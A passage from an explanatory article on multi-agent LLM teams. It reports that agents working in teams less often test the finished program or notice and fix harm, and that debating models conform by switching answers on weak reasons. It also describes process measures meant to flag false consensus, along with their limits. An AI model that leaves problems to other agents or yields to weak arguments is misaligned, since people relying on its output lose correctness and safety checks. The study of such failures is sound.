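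Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. This evidence is correlational. On the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The score also measures caution rather than correctness, since catching more cases means treating more patients at higher cost.

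In a peer debate, a lead would probably have a narrower job, such as checking a minority's objection before the group can settle on an answer. That design is untested here and would fail if the lead were no better than the others at recognising a correct objection.

### Noticing false consensus without an answer key

Outside tests with an answer key, nobody knows whether the answer a group agrees on is right. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs in how the group reached agreement. Another model rates the reasons in each message from 0 to 1, and a program combines these ratings with the record of who changed which answer.

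Take the cyclist question again. A and B open with 15 km/h and C with 20. A switches to 20 in the second round, with reasons rated 0.4, and B follows in the third, with reasons rated 0.3. The measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | How it works for multiple-choice answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Average rating of the reasons for each change, with 0 for every unchanged answer | 0.12 |
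| Influence asymmetry | 0 if all models win over others equally, 1 if only one does | 0.44 |
| Balance | Falls to 0 if all the convergence happens in one round | 0 |
| Stability | Share of models whose final answer is at least as popular among their peers as any other | 1 |

Engagement is low because the reasons were weak, and influence is uneven because most of it came from C. Stability is perfect, but any unanimous group gets a perfect stability score, whether its answer is right or wrong. High stability is therefore reassuring only when the other measures are also good. A fifth measure, responsiveness, counts switches towards better-supported answers, so conformity can raise it.

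On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, the average of the process measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the opening majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases and groups with low scores in 40%. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because a group can hardly recover from a wrong majority unless someone changes an answer, and changing answers raises engagement. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest process scores, which is further evidence that more changing of answers is not always better.

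The measures also matched human preferences. In debates about city planning and politics, which have no correct answers, the measures identified the debate that people preferred in 70% to 75% of pairs, compared with 51% to 57% for consensus. But Pitre and colleagues had asked people to judge engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so some agreement with the measures was built in.

These measures can't detect an error that all the models share from the start. If A, B and C all open with 20, no model changes its answer, so there is no influence to measure, just as when all three open with 15. The measures also depend heavily on the ratings. If 20 had been the right answer, the same switches would have been a successful correction, and only higher ratings for the reasons could have shown the difference. Low scores are therefore a reason to check an answer, for example with a fresh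 set of independent answers, but they don't prove it wrong.

Finally, the influence measure is appropriate only if all members should have an equal say. But a model with the right answer should persuade the others, and a safety lead who overrules eight coders would look like a dominating participant. Anyone who gives one member special authority needs to judge its influence by whether its objections hold up when checked.
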